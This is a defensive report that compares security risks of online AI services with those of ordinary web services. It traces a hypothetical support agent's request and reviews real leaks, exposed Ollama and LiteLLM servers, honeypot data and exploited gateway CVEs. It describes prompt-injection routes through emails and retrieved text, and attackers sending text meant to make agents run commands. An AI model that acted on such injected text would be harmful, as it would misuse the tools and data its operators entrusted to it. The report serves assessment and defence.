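# Security threats to online AI services, compared with those of ordinary web services

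## The parts of an online AI service and the test for a new risk

An online AI service is a website, app or programming interface that answers requests with a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and the chat window on a bank's help page are both examples. Most of the service is ordinary web software, with pages, logins, databases and rented servers, so it can fail in all the usual ways. It also has parts that a typical website in 2015 lacked: the model, the text that reaches it from many people, and often outside companies that carry and process this text.

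Existing web security already deals with some of the threats to an online AI service. Which threats it covers depends a good deal on where in the service the weakness is, so it helps to follow one request all the way through.

### One request, from the browser and back

A hypothetical online shop sells kitchen goods and has a support assistant on its site. The assistant reads the shop's help pages and customers' emails, looks up orders, and issues refunds of up to $50 without involving staff. This kind of assistant is called an agent, which is a model that calls tools over several steps towards a goal. A tool is a function the model can call, and the tools here are the order lookup and the refund.

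A customer types that a $38 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The browser sends the message to the shop's server over an encrypted connection, along with a cookie that identifies the login. The customer controls everything the browser sends, including the parts the page normally fills in, because anyone can write a program that sends the server something else. The customer and the shop can read the message. If the shop pays a content delivery network to receive its traffic, that company can usually read the message too, because it decrypts the traffic for the shop. An eavesdropper on the connection can see only the amount and timing of the data.

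The shop's application checks the cookie, finds the account and begins to assemble the context, which is all the text given to the model for one answer. The context starts with the developers' instructions (be polite, discuss only orders, refund at most $50) and descriptions of the two tools, followed by the conversation so far. The shop controls the instructions, and its staff can read them. They are part of the hidden context, which the service does not show the customer. The application also saves the conversation to a database, where anyone with access can read it later.

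The next step is retrieval, which fetches documents and adds them to the context before the model answers. The application searches the help pages and the support mailbox for passages about cracked goods and pastes in the best matches. Staff write the help pages, but anyone who knows the support address can send an email to the mailbox. Anything the search returns may appear in the reply, so the search in effect determines who can read the mailbox. Prompt injection, which is text that makes a model depart from what the application's developer intended, also becomes possible at this step. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces it to developers who combine their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the output as if a firm boundary had separated the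 two.

The finished context goes to the gateway, which is software the shop runs to send its applications' requests to several models. The gateway picks a model and attaches one of its stored keys, which is used to bill the shop. Many gateways also keep a copy of each request and reply for debugging. The shop's administrators control the gateway and can read everything that passes through it.

After the gateway, the text leaves the shop and goes to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers for other services. It sometimes passes first through a router, a company that forwards each request to one of several providers. Encryption protects the text as it travels between these companies, but they can ordinarily read it themselves, because a router opens the request to forward it and the provider needs the plain text to run the model. The provider also controls the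 model, and can replace it or change its settings on machines the shop cannot inspect.

The model receives the context as a single sequence of tokens. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, and is also the unit used for billing. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. A heading that marks a passage as "customer email" is also just tokens in that sequence. The model can output only text, so to look up the order, it writes a short structured request containing the name of the lookup tool and an order number, and the application has to carry out the request.

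The application does so with the shop's own database credentials, since the customer has none. It adds the order record to the context and sends the whole context through the gateway to the provider again. This time the model's output names the refund tool and the amount, $38. The application issues the refund, adds the confirmation and sends everything a third time, and the model then writes its reply. Answering one question has therefore taken three requests to the provider, each containing the retrieved emails. The tool results also add new text to the context. The order record may contain a delivery note that a customer typed, and if another company runs a tool, that company reads the requests and writes the results. An assessor should find out here whether the $50 limit is in the refund tool's code, which enforces it whatever the model writes, or in the instructions, which the model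 might not follow.

The reply passes back through the provider and the gateway to the application, which stores it and sends it to the browser. Anyone whose text reached the context could have influenced the wording, including a stranger who emailed the shop last week. If the page treats the reply as web code when displaying it, the shop is exposed to cross-site scripting, a long-standing problem in ordinary web services.

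### The ordinary weaknesses

In cross-site scripting, a site inserts someone's text into a page without marking it as text, so a visitor's browser runs it as a script, which can then act on the site as that visitor. Sites usually prevent this by encoding the text first, so that characters with a special meaning in web code appear on the screen as plain characters.

SQL injection is the same mistake made with a database. Applications use the language SQL to query databases, and the flaw arises when a developer builds a query by joining strings. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes free security guidance, gives an example in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*. The application takes a fixed command that fetches an account balance and appends whatever the visitor typed as a name. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name changes the command.

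The defence against SQL injection is the parameterised query. The developer writes the complete command in advance, with a placeholder for the customer's name, and passes the name to the database separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats whatever the user enters only as a name. If an attacker enters a piece of SQL, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name. OWASP strongly discourages the alternative of "escaping" dangerous characters one by one, because it can't be guaranteed to stop every injection. It also recommends giving each database account only the rights it needs, which limits the damage if an injection succeeds.

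Broken access control means users can act outside their permissions. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026), which reproduces OWASP's description, includes the most common textbook example, in which a user opens someone else's account by supplying its identifier. At the shop, a customer could change the order number in the page's address from 1182 to 1183 and see a stranger's purchase. To prevent this, the server has to check on every request that the order belongs to the logged-in account, and refuse access by default.

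A misconfiguration is an error in a system's settings, and the code itself may be sound. For example, an administrator might leave the factory password in place or a debugging page switched on. The remedy is to correct the setting and check regularly that it stays correct.

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses. Suppose the shop lets customers paste a link to a photo of the damage, which its server then downloads. An attacker could paste the address of a machine inside the shop's network, which the server can reach but the attacker cannot. The shop can prevent this with a list of permitted destinations, backed by network rules.

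A confused deputy is a privileged program that is led to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells the original story, which he calls nearly true. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code) in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write in that directory because it stored usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

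Hardy finds that the obvious fixes fail. The compiler cannot refuse to write into other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there, and a list of forbidden file names would need revising whenever somebody added a sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for a program to declare whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources and could not keep them separate. He proposes using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it, so someone without a capability for the billing file cannot direct output there.

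The shop's assistant is in a similar position to that compiler, because it can spend the shop's money and it acts on text from people who cannot spend it themselves.

### The OWASP Top 10 and what its figures measure

The OWASP Top 10 is the standard checklist of web weaknesses (current edition: *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks*, 2025). The right-hand column below gives an invented example of each category at the shop.

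| Rank | Category | What it could look like at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken access control | A customer opens a stranger's order by changing a number |
| 2 | Security misconfiguration | The admin page still accepts the factory password |
| 3 | Software supply chain failures | A library the application depends on arrives with hostile code in it |
| 4 | Cryptographic failures | Saved conversations sit unencrypted on a backup disk |
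| 5 | Injection | The search box passes SQL to the database |
| 6 | Insecure design | Nobody planned for two refund claims on one order |
| 7 | Authentication failures | An attacker can guess password-reset links |
| 8 | Software or data integrity failures | The server installs an update without checking its signature |
| 9 | Security logging and alerting failures | Five hundred refunds go out in one night and no alarm sounds |
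| 10 | Mishandling of exceptional conditions | The refund check crashes and the refund goes through |

Cross-site scripting and SQL injection both fall under injection. Server-side request forgery had its own category in the previous edition, but OWASP merged it into broken access control in 2025.

The figures behind the list come from security firms and other donors, who contributed test results for over 2.8 million applications. Each figure is the share of tested applications in which testers found a given weakness at least once, so an application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four. The figure is 3.73% for broken access control, a group of 40 weaknesses, and 3.00% for misconfiguration, a group of 16.

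These percentages probably show how common a typical weakness in each group is, not how likely a particular site is to have at least one. Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* quotes OWASP as also stating that 100% of the applications tested had some form of broken access control. The two figures conflict if 3.73% is the share of applications with at least one of the forty weaknesses, but not if it is an average over the forty, each measured separately. OWASP's phrase "on average" suggests the 3.73% is such an average. If we assume for simplicity that testers checked every application for every weakness, the forty shares add up to 40 × 3.73%, or about 149%, and the share of applications with at least one weakness could be anywhere from 3.73% (if the same few applications have all of them) to 100%. For misconfiguration, the shares add up to 48%, so the range is 3% to 48%.

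The share alone does not determine a category's rank either. Cryptographic failures score 3.80%, higher than broken access control, but rank fourth because OWASP also considers how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much harm follows. OWASP fills two of the ten places from a survey of practitioners because test data lag behind new kinds of flaw, which tools can take years to detect reliably. This lag is a limitation for AI services, and OWASP covers their particular risks in a separate list, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications.

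*Twenty Years of OWASP Top 10*, by Muhammad, Poll and Vranken of Radboud University, compares the OWASP list with the 2025 Top 25 from MITRE, the organisation that maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. MITRE ranks weaknesses by the number of published vulnerabilities, which gives a quite different order, with cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second. David C, however, describes SQL injection as now rare in websites. They may both be right, because they are counting different things. A complete cure for SQL injection has existed for many years, yet developers still ship software without it. The comparison between AI services and ordinary ones depends mostly on whether anyone knows how to remove a weakness, rather than on how often it occurs.

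### Three grades

An assessor can ask two questions about each threat. The first is whether the weakness lies in ordinary software and its settings, in the model, in the text the model reads, or in a company that handles the text. The answer shows who can repair it, since the shop can change its own database but not its provider's servers. The second is whether the ordinary fix removes the weakness, which determines the risk's grade. A risk is *inherited* if the ordinary fix removes it, *altered* if the ordinary fix is needed but not enough, and *new* if no ordinary fix removes it.

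An ordinary fix is one that a competent web team would apply to any site, whether or not it uses a model. A fix removes a risk only if it defeats the attack whatever the attacker sends, as a parameterised query does against SQL injection, and leaves the service able to do its job. A filter that catches most attempts only reduces the risk. Switching the assistant off would remove nearly every risk, but it does not count because the service could no longer do its job.

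An open database is easy to grade. If the shop keeps its saved conversations in a database that accepts connections from anywhere on the internet and requires no password, anyone who finds the address can copy them all. The weakness is in the database's settings, and the shop can fix it by requiring a login and blocking outside connections. Strangers can then no longer get in this way, so the risk is inherited. The conversations may well be more sensitive than a list of orders, because people tell a chat assistant things they would never put in an order form. That would make the damage worse and the repair more urgent, but the risk would still be graded as inherited.

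A sceptic may reply that every risk looks old if described abstractly enough, and this is partly true. Austria's national computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), calls the confusion of data with code a "never-ending story" to which language models add a twist. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces the problem back to the 1960s, when playing a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone gave the caller free calls because the network carried its control signals on the same line as the voices. Data and commands also share a channel in buffer overflows (over-long input that a computer ends up executing as commands), SQL injection and prompt injection.

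An old risk can also be described in a way that makes it sound new. "Strangers download people's private conversations with an AI" sounds like a threat of the 2020s, but it is another case of the open database. Whether a risk looks old or new depends heavily on the level of description, which is a matter of taste. The person responsible for the shop needs to know whether a known fix works, which is much less a matter of taste.

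AT&T could change the tones that controlled its phone network or try to keep them secret, but neither fixed the general problem. A redesign, in use by the 1980s, fixed it by moving the control signals to a separate channel, so whistling the tones no longer worked. Parameterised queries similarly separate commands from data in a database. Schneier argues that nobody can yet do this for a language model, because its usefulness depends on taking direction from the text it receives.

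People who accept the test can still disagree about a grade. David C argues that developers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a language model, which is "inherently confusable". Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from a company that sells code-scanning tools, argues that Hardy's capabilities are the right answer for agents too. The two positions may be closer than they sound. If the shop gives the assistant a capability for only this customer's orders, a misled assistant cannot refund a stranger's order, but it can still refund this customer for a kettle that arrived in perfect condition. The capability limits the damage a misled assistant can do, and David C also recommends limits of that general kind, enforced by ordinary code outside the model.

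Grades can also go out of date. Schneier expects that some researcher will eventually work out how to separate data from control in a model. If such a method becomes as routine as the parameterised query, some risks that have no ordinary fix today will have one.

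## Ordinary weaknesses in storage, access checks and server software

An assessor of the kitchen shop can begin with the weaknesses that have ordinary fixes, since these are often the easiest for an attacker to find. The assessor first lists every place that stores conversations, every address where the shop's machines accept connections from the internet, and every server program running on them. The assessor then tries to access each item on the list twice, once without logging in and once logged in as a customer who should not have access.

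Conversations are usually stored in more places than the developers expect. At the shop, these include the database behind the chat window, the gateway's debugging copies, the support mailbox, the photos customers upload, the error logs, the nightly backups and any link a customer has shared. Each has its own settings, so requiring a login for the database does not protect the backup.

The assessor should work from a connection outside the shop, because machines on an internal network often accept each other's connections without a login. The assessor could create two customers, Anna and Ben, and give Anna a conversation containing a made-up phrase that appears nowhere else. A visitor without a login should never be able to reach that phrase, and neither should Ben, whether he changes a number in a web address or asks the assistant about Anna's order. The assistant looks up orders with the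 shop's own credentials, so the lookup tool's code has to check which customer is logged in.

### Stores with no login

302.ai, run by a Hong Kong company, sells access to many companies' models through one account. On 2 August 2026, researchers found that anyone on the internet could read one of its storage buckets (file containers in a rented cloud, here Microsoft's Azure). Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* puts the contents at 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes. Images, video and audio took up nearly all of the space. The most sensitive part was probably a much smaller set of over 144,000 chat logs, containing users' prompts and the replies, and more than 26,000 archives of conversations and accompanying files. Some logs contained birth dates and home addresses. Others came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer, whose customers had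 probably never heard of 302.ai.

Cybernews told the company on 11 August and saw the bucket closed on 8 September. It has no evidence that anyone malicious read or copied the files, but this is weak reassurance because an outsider cannot see who else has visited a bucket. The owner can if it keeps access records, but 302.ai's owner did not reply to the researchers, according to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*. Nobody has established how long the bucket was open before August.

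The weakness here is a misconfiguration. The shop can avoid it by making every bucket private and blocking public access for the whole cloud account, so that a mistake in one bucket's settings cannot expose its files. When a customer needs to see a photo, the application can issue a link that expires after a few minutes.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, left a database open to the internet in January 2025, just as its R1 model was making it famous. Wiz, a cloud-security firm, listed about thirty of DeepSeek's web addresses, most of which looked harmless. Websites normally accept connections on ports 80 and 443, where a port is a number that identifies a program's connection point on a machine. Wiz also tried other ports and found a ClickHouse database on 8123 and 9000 that required no password. Anyone could query it from a browser, using a page for typing SQL that comes with ClickHouse. One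 table held over a million log entries, with chat messages and secret keys in plain text. Wiz thinks an attacker might also have been able to read files from the server, depending on its settings, but did not try. DeepSeek closed the database promptly. Fortune (2025) repeats Wiz's claim that the search took only minutes.

The DeepSeek conversations leaked from a logging system. Developers may guard the main database but copy its contents into logs that get less attention. Vyro AI, which makes the chat apps Chatly and Chatbotx, also exposed its logs in 2025. SC Media's *Misconfiguration prompts immense generative AI app data exposure* describes 116 gigabytes of them on an open server running Elasticsearch, a search system that many companies use for logs. The logs covered a week at most, but they held users' prompts and bearer tokens, which are strings a program presents to prove that a user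 has already logged in. Someone with a copied token might have opened the user's account and read the entire chat history. The shop should therefore protect its logs as well as it protects the conversations, and keep tokens and keys out of them.

### Logins that prove too little

Requiring a login does not protect stored data if anyone can get a login. Chat & Ask AI, an app from the Turkish company Codeway, passes its users' messages to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and stores the chat histories itself in Firebase, Google's ready-made back end for mobile apps. Codeway's Firebase settings let anyone become an authenticated user and read everyone's messages. According to Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak*, a researcher who goes by Harry could access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. He checked this estimate on a sample of over a million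 messages.

Codeway fixed the Firebase fault in all its products within hours of hearing from Harry in January 2026. Harry also scanned 200 iOS apps, not only AI apps, and found the same mistake in 103 of them, according to *Приватные чаты пользователей приложения Chat & Ask AI попали в открытый доступ* (2026) in the Russian security magazine Хакер. Researchers have known about this problem for years.

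Bondu, which sells AI-enabled stuffed toys, let anyone with a Gmail account log in to its web console. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that these visitors could then read more than 50,000 transcripts of children talking to their toys. Google's login identified each visitor, but Bondu also needed to check what that visitor was allowed to open.

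McHire, the recruitment site that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use, had a weak login and a missing access check. Applicants talk to Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025 the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed because the chatbot seemed to choose from preset replies. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, their account on ian.sh, reports that a login page for Paradox.ai's staff then accepted "123456" as both username and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant. They applied for a job there and noticed that the request for their own application contained a number close to 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the server returned another applicant's name, address and phone number, along with a token for logging in as that person.

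IDOR stands for insecure direct object reference, a form of broken access control. Changing order 1182 to 1183 at the shop exploits the same flaw. Krebs on Security (2025) attributes the exposure to the weak password, but changing the password alone would have left much of the problem, because anyone with an ordinary McHire account and access to one restaurant's inbox could also have altered the number.

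News reports said 64 million applicants were exposed. That figure is an estimate, based on the applicant number, of how many records the researchers could have opened, and it may count repeat applicants more than once. McDonald's said the researchers had viewed five records, according to Communications of the ACM. Paradox.ai disabled the password within two hours of the researchers' message and confirmed the next day that it had fixed both faults.

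An application can also check a user's permissions correctly and then return someone else's data. ChatGPT did this on 20 March 2023, when some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, the open-source library its server used to read user information from a cache, a fast temporary store. The library reused a pool of connections to the cache. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection received it. The leftover data was usually the wrong type for the new request and caused an error, but when the type matched, one user received another's details.

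That morning, a change to OpenAI's server had caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over nine hours, the bug may have shown other users the payment details of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers. These details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of cards, but never full card numbers. OpenAI patched the library and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it.

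Logging in once as Ben would probably not have revealed this bug, because it appeared only when a request was cancelled at the wrong moment. A better test would simulate hundreds of customers at once and cancel some of their requests midway. The check OpenAI added is also useful because it catches mix-ups whatever their cause.

### Links that users did not mean to publish

ChatGPT users could also expose their own conversations. When someone created a link to share a chat, they could tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", which was unticked by default. Text beside the option explained that this allowed the chat to appear in web searches. In the summer of 2025 the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared conversations in Google's results, according to The Washington Times (2025). Search Engine Journal reports that the contents included names, résumés, emotional reflections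 and confidential work.

Every access check worked as designed here. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, thinks users' confusion was reasonable, though some commentators thought the option was too clear to misunderstand. To understand the checkbox, a user had to know that anyone who has a link can read the page even if the link is impossible to guess, and that a website can decide whether search engines list its pages. Hardly anyone who shares a chat with a friend also wants it on Google, so a user might well assume that the checkbox meant something else.

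Clearer wording would probably have helped only a little. In Willison's other example, people published humiliating conversations through Meta AI's app even though its "Post to feed" button has a clear notice that anyone can see the post. OpenAI removed its option within days. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the feature gave people too many chances to share things by accident (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*).

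This is a case of insecure design, sixth on the OWASP list. If the shop wants shareable chats, it can keep them out of search engines permanently and make the links expire. The assessor can search the web for the address that every shared link starts with. The assessor should also check for copies that search engines still hold, because OpenAI had to get existing results removed after it withdrew the option.

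### What a leaked conversation contains

These weaknesses are all inherited from ordinary web services, but they do more damage when the stored data includes conversations, because users can type anything into a chat box. Customers of a kitchen shop might explain that they need a lighter pan because of arthritis, or paste in a whole email thread with a card number near the bottom. The shop cannot know in advance what a leak would reveal, and customers cannot change their medical history as they would a stolen password. Conversations on general-purpose services are far more intimate. Users of Chat & Ask AI had asked for painless ways to kill themselves and for help with suicide notes. 302.ai's storage bucket held company documents as well as private ones.

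Deleting old conversations limits the damage from a leak. Mint's *Twin AI data leaks expose over a billion personal KYC records* describes an open bucket belonging to another Codeway app, a video generator, which held every file users had uploaded since the app's launch in June 2023, over 12 terabytes. If the kitchen shop has 2,000 conversations a day and deletes them after 30 days, a thief who copies all the stored conversations gets 60,000, compared with nearly 1.5 million if the shop keeps them for two years. The application can also remove card numbers and passwords before it saves a message. This works fairly well for secrets with a regular format but poorly for a sentence about someone's illness.

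### Model servers that answer strangers

The shop might use a free program called Ollama to run a small model on its own machine for a job like sorting emails. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from that machine. A developer who wants to reach it from a laptop can change one setting, but Ollama has no login of its own, so it will then accept requests from anyone who can connect to the machine. Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, lists the defaults of four programs an assessor may come across.

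| Program | What it does | Who can connect by default | Login by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs models | The same machine only (port 11434) | None |
| LiteLLM | Gateway to many models | Any network the machine is on (port 4000) | The operator has to set one up |
| LangServe | Turns a language-model program into a web service | Normally the same machine only (port 8000) | None |
| OpenClaw | Agent | The same machine only (port 18789) | Required |

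OpenClaw has the safest defaults of the four, but they protect only the people who keep them. HotHardware reports that, when the program was still called Moltbot, researchers found thousands of its control pages open to the internet without a login. The pages exposed chat histories and the keys to other services.

The best-known count of open servers is of Ollama hosts. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% were in China. The total is cumulative, so the number open on any given day was much lower. More than a third of the hosts appeared only once, while about 23,000 that were regularly online produced most of the observations. Home internet connections often change address, so the total may also count the same computer several times.

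Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a count of 21,100 hosts on a single day in September 2025. More than half were in one Amazon network, and most of the hosts there ran 49 or more different services. Real servers rarely do that, so Censys concluded that many were honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to record attacks. Excluding the suspicious hosts left about 10,600. Censys put two harmless questions to the models on these, and 1,500 hosts answered at least one, though some of the others may just have been too slow to respond. The number of real Ollama servers that a stranger could use that day was therefore probably between 1,500 and 10,600, which is still a lot but far fewer than 175,000.

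SentinelLABS also found that 48% of the hosts it studied advertised tool calling, and it considers open servers that do so the most serious risk it saw. That figure may overstate the danger, because a host can advertise tool calling when no application is connected to carry out the model's requests. The danger is real where an application does carry them out or adds company documents to the context, because a stranger can ask for the documents.

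An assessor should scan every port on the shop's machines. Censys found over a quarter of the Ollama servers on ports other than 11434, the default port, and suspects that some owners had moved them to hide them.

### What the decoys recorded

GreyNoise and others have used honeypots to find out who looks for these servers. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to it either connected by mistake or was looking for something.

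GreyNoise, which sells data about internet scanning, ran decoys that imitated Ollama and counted 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses accounted for 80,469 of them, or 88%, over eleven days. Requests from these addresses named more than 73 models and included messages such as "hi" and "How many states are there in the United States?". GreyNoise thinks the senders were looking for misconfigured gateways that would let a stranger use commercial models at the owner's expense. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, saw the same question in the logs of another decoy and believes the senders mostly want to use open models, not necessarily to break into them. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise told IT Brew that a list of open models would be valuable to brokers who sell access.

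GreyNoise attributes the 80,469 sessions to a professional attacker, because the same two addresses had previously tried to exploit over 200 known flaws. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since hosting companies rent the same address to successive customers. A smaller campaign used server-side request forgery, trying to make Ollama's model-download function contact an outside address, and GreyNoise thinks security researchers were probably behind it. So one persistent scanner produced most of the 91,000 sessions. They show that someone is compiling a list of open servers, but researchers cannot learn from a decoy how many real servers are on the list or what happened to them.

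Zenity's decoys imitated all four programs in the table, on several cloud providers, from 22 February to 3 June 2026. About 60,000 requests, from 235 addresses, only checked whether the server was working, and about 31,000 were for its list of models. One source sent "Hi" to each of eight models exactly 2,619 times. Another sent "hello" to 31 models in about 23,000 requests while trying 40 different keys, including LiteLLM's default. None of this traffic exploited a software flaw. Zenity infers a malicious campaign from the volume, the lack of any verified harmless purpose and the bad reputation of nine of the ten busiest addresses. Volume is poor evidence of intent, since a badly written script can also send many requests. The decoys had no customers or company documents behind them, so Zenity could not observe what the same people do on a server that has both.

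Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes what can follow such scans. Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM, Ollama, Langflow (a tool for building agents) and several similar programs. Some attackers installed cryptocurrency miners, which use the victim's computer to earn money for someone else. On LiteLLM, attackers read the gateway's master key from the running program's memory because it was not stored on disk. This required a good knowledge of LiteLLM's code. Others sent text intended to make an agent run a command that would contact an address they were watching. Wiz did not capture the wording of these messages, so its example is a reconstruction.

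Wiz does not give the number of sessions or attackers, so its post shows which techniques attackers use but not how common they are. A real victim may also suffer different harm from the mining seen here. Mining can make money from a machine that holds nothing else of value, but an attacker who found the shop's conversations might prefer to copy them quietly.

GreyNoise, Zenity, Wiz, Censys and SentinelOne, the parent company of SentinelLABS, all sell products that help customers find or protect such servers. This commercial interest may affect how they label activity, such as counting a "hi" message as an attack session, but it is no reason to think their logs are wrong.

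Scans of real servers fill part of the gap. Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways in February 2026, and 294 (9.6%) accepted the default master key, sk-1234, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*. Of these, 191 required no key at all. A few may have been decoys, as in the Ollama count. On the rest, a stranger could act as administrator of a program that can hold the company's keys for every model it uses.

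### Three flaws in one gateway

A gateway with a good key can still have flaws in its own code. Attackers exploited at least three in LiteLLM during 2026, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added all three to its catalogue of flaws with evidence of active exploitation. A listing does not give the number of victims, but it means the evidence of attacks comes from more than a security company's blog.

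LiteLLM had an SQL injection flaw, publicly identified as CVE-2026-42208. LiteLLM checks each caller's key against a database, but it put the key in the query text instead of passing it as a parameter, so an attacker could send SQL in place of a key. Paganini (2026) writes in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* that attacks began within days of the flaw's publication.

The other two involve tool servers, which are programs that provide tools to models, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Some tool servers run on the gateway's own machine, and their settings include the command that starts them. LiteLLM let users test these settings before saving them, and the test ran whatever command the user supplied. Anyone with a login could therefore run commands on the machine, according to The Hacker News (2026). This flaw, CVE-2026-42271, affects versions from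 1.74.2 up to but not including 1.83.7.

Attackers used this flaw to install a cryptocurrency miner on Wiz's decoys. Their command also returned the reply that a working tool server would send, so the test appeared to succeed. An attacker who combines this flaw with one in Starlette, a web framework, doesn't need to log in. Wiz cites other researchers who have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that use both flaws.

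CVE-2026-59822 is a login bypass in LiteLLM. Callers could send either a LiteLLM key or a token for LiteLLM to pass on to a tool server, and both went in the same place. According to Corgea, which sells code-scanning tools, LiteLLM treated any credential that failed its key check as a tool-server token and let the request continue with an empty user record. A caller could therefore get past the login with an invented key.

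An outsider with an invented key could list the gateway's tools, call them and reach the services behind them, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026). If the shop had connected its refund tool this way, a stranger could have called it without having to mislead the model. Version 1.84.0 fixes the flaw, according to the US government's record of it, NVD's *CVE-2026-59822 Detail* (2026). LiteLLM now passes on an unrecognised credential only if every tool server in the request is set up to use such credentials, and otherwise refuses.

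Wiz reports that attackers used the bypass against its decoys. But its example is a request for a list of models, whereas NVD locates the flaw in the part of LiteLLM that handles tools. The sender may just have been looking for any gateway that accepts a made-up key. CISA's listing of 2 September 2026 is stronger evidence. The agency added seven flaws that day, including the one in Starlette, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

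### Closing the servers

The open servers, default keys and three LiteLLM flaws are also inherited risks. The text that attackers sent to Wiz's agents differs because the ordinary fix, a login, does not fully block it. A login keeps strangers from sending the text directly, but a customer or an incoming email can still deliver the same words.

The shop should first take its model servers and gateway off the public internet. This won't affect customers, who only need to reach the application. Each server should accept connections only from the machines that use it, and should require a login even from those. The assessor can then confirm that the gateway no longer accepts its default key and that it runs LiteLLM 1.84.0 or later, which fixes both tool-server flaws. If the shop can't update immediately, it can block the addresses that lead to the tools.

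Prompt updates will not protect the gateway from a flaw that nobody has published yet. Wiz observes that attackers sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw as soon as its fix appears in the public code, before it has a CVE number. The shop can limit what an attacker gains from a break-in by giving the gateway access to only the tools and cloud services it needs, and by blocking outgoing connections except to its model providers. Blocking those connections would also have hindered the miners, which had to be downloaded from outside.

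GreyNoise and Zenity recommend alerts for the messages that scanners send most often. These alerts would be useless on a customer-facing chat, because real customers often send "hi" too. On a model server that only the application should reach, any request from outside should trigger an alarm, whatever its content. Wiz also suggests an alarm for when a model server or gateway starts a command shell, which it rarely needs to do.

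If the assessor finds that a gateway has been open, the shop should close it, replace every key it held and every password its tools could reach, and then search the logs for tool calls that no customer or member of staff made. Replacing the keys is necessary because somebody may already have copied them, and the old keys will still work after the update.

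## Outside companies that receive the prompts

A business that runs an AI service can secure every server it owns and still have its customers' conversations leak, because it sends those conversations to other companies. Its gateway passes each prompt to a router or an inference provider, which may pass it on to a company the business doesn't know about. An assessor needs to find out who receives the prompts and what they keep.

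The shop may not be able to check much of this itself. A commentary from RUSI, a British security think tank, argues that customers of AI companies may lack both the bargaining power to demand answers from suppliers further up the chain and the technical means to see what those suppliers do. People therefore often trust suppliers without checking them.

### Following one prompt

The assessor can take a single prompt, such as the one about the cracked kettle, and ask whether each company on its route can decrypt the prompt, whether it logs the prompt, and how long it keeps the log. The table shows a long route, and many services will send prompts through fewer companies.

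| Stop | Why it can read the prompt | Copies to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's application and gateway | They assemble the prompt | Chat database, debugging logs, backups |
| Router | It opens each request to see which model the shop wants | Request logs |
| Reseller, which sells access to a model that another company runs | It opens each request to forward it under its own account | Any logging it has switched on |
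| Inference provider | It needs the text to run the model | Request logs, abuse monitoring, samples for software tests |
| Model developer | It receives the text only if the provider forwards the request | Request logs, training data |

Each of these companies can read the prompt even when it is encrypted in transit, because that encryption protects only one connection at a time. When the gateway connects to the router, the two agree on a key that nobody else has, and the gateway encrypts the prompt with it. The router decrypts the prompt, chooses a provider and opens a second connection with a different key, which it shares with the provider.

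The shop cannot avoid this by encrypting the prompt before sending it, because a model calculates each token from the tokens before it and would produce nonsense from encrypted text. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for everyday use with a large model. A backup company, by contrast, can store encrypted files without being able to read them.

An inference provider can also see much more than the user's question. Security Arsenal, a security company, describes a decoy model server that strangers found by scanning. They relabelled it with the names of popular models and listed it in directories of free models. A developer's coding agent then connected to it and sent a request containing the conversation so far, a list of the developer's files and a description of every tool the agent could run on the developer's machine. At the shop, the equivalent request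 would contain the hidden instructions, the order record and any customer emails the search had found.

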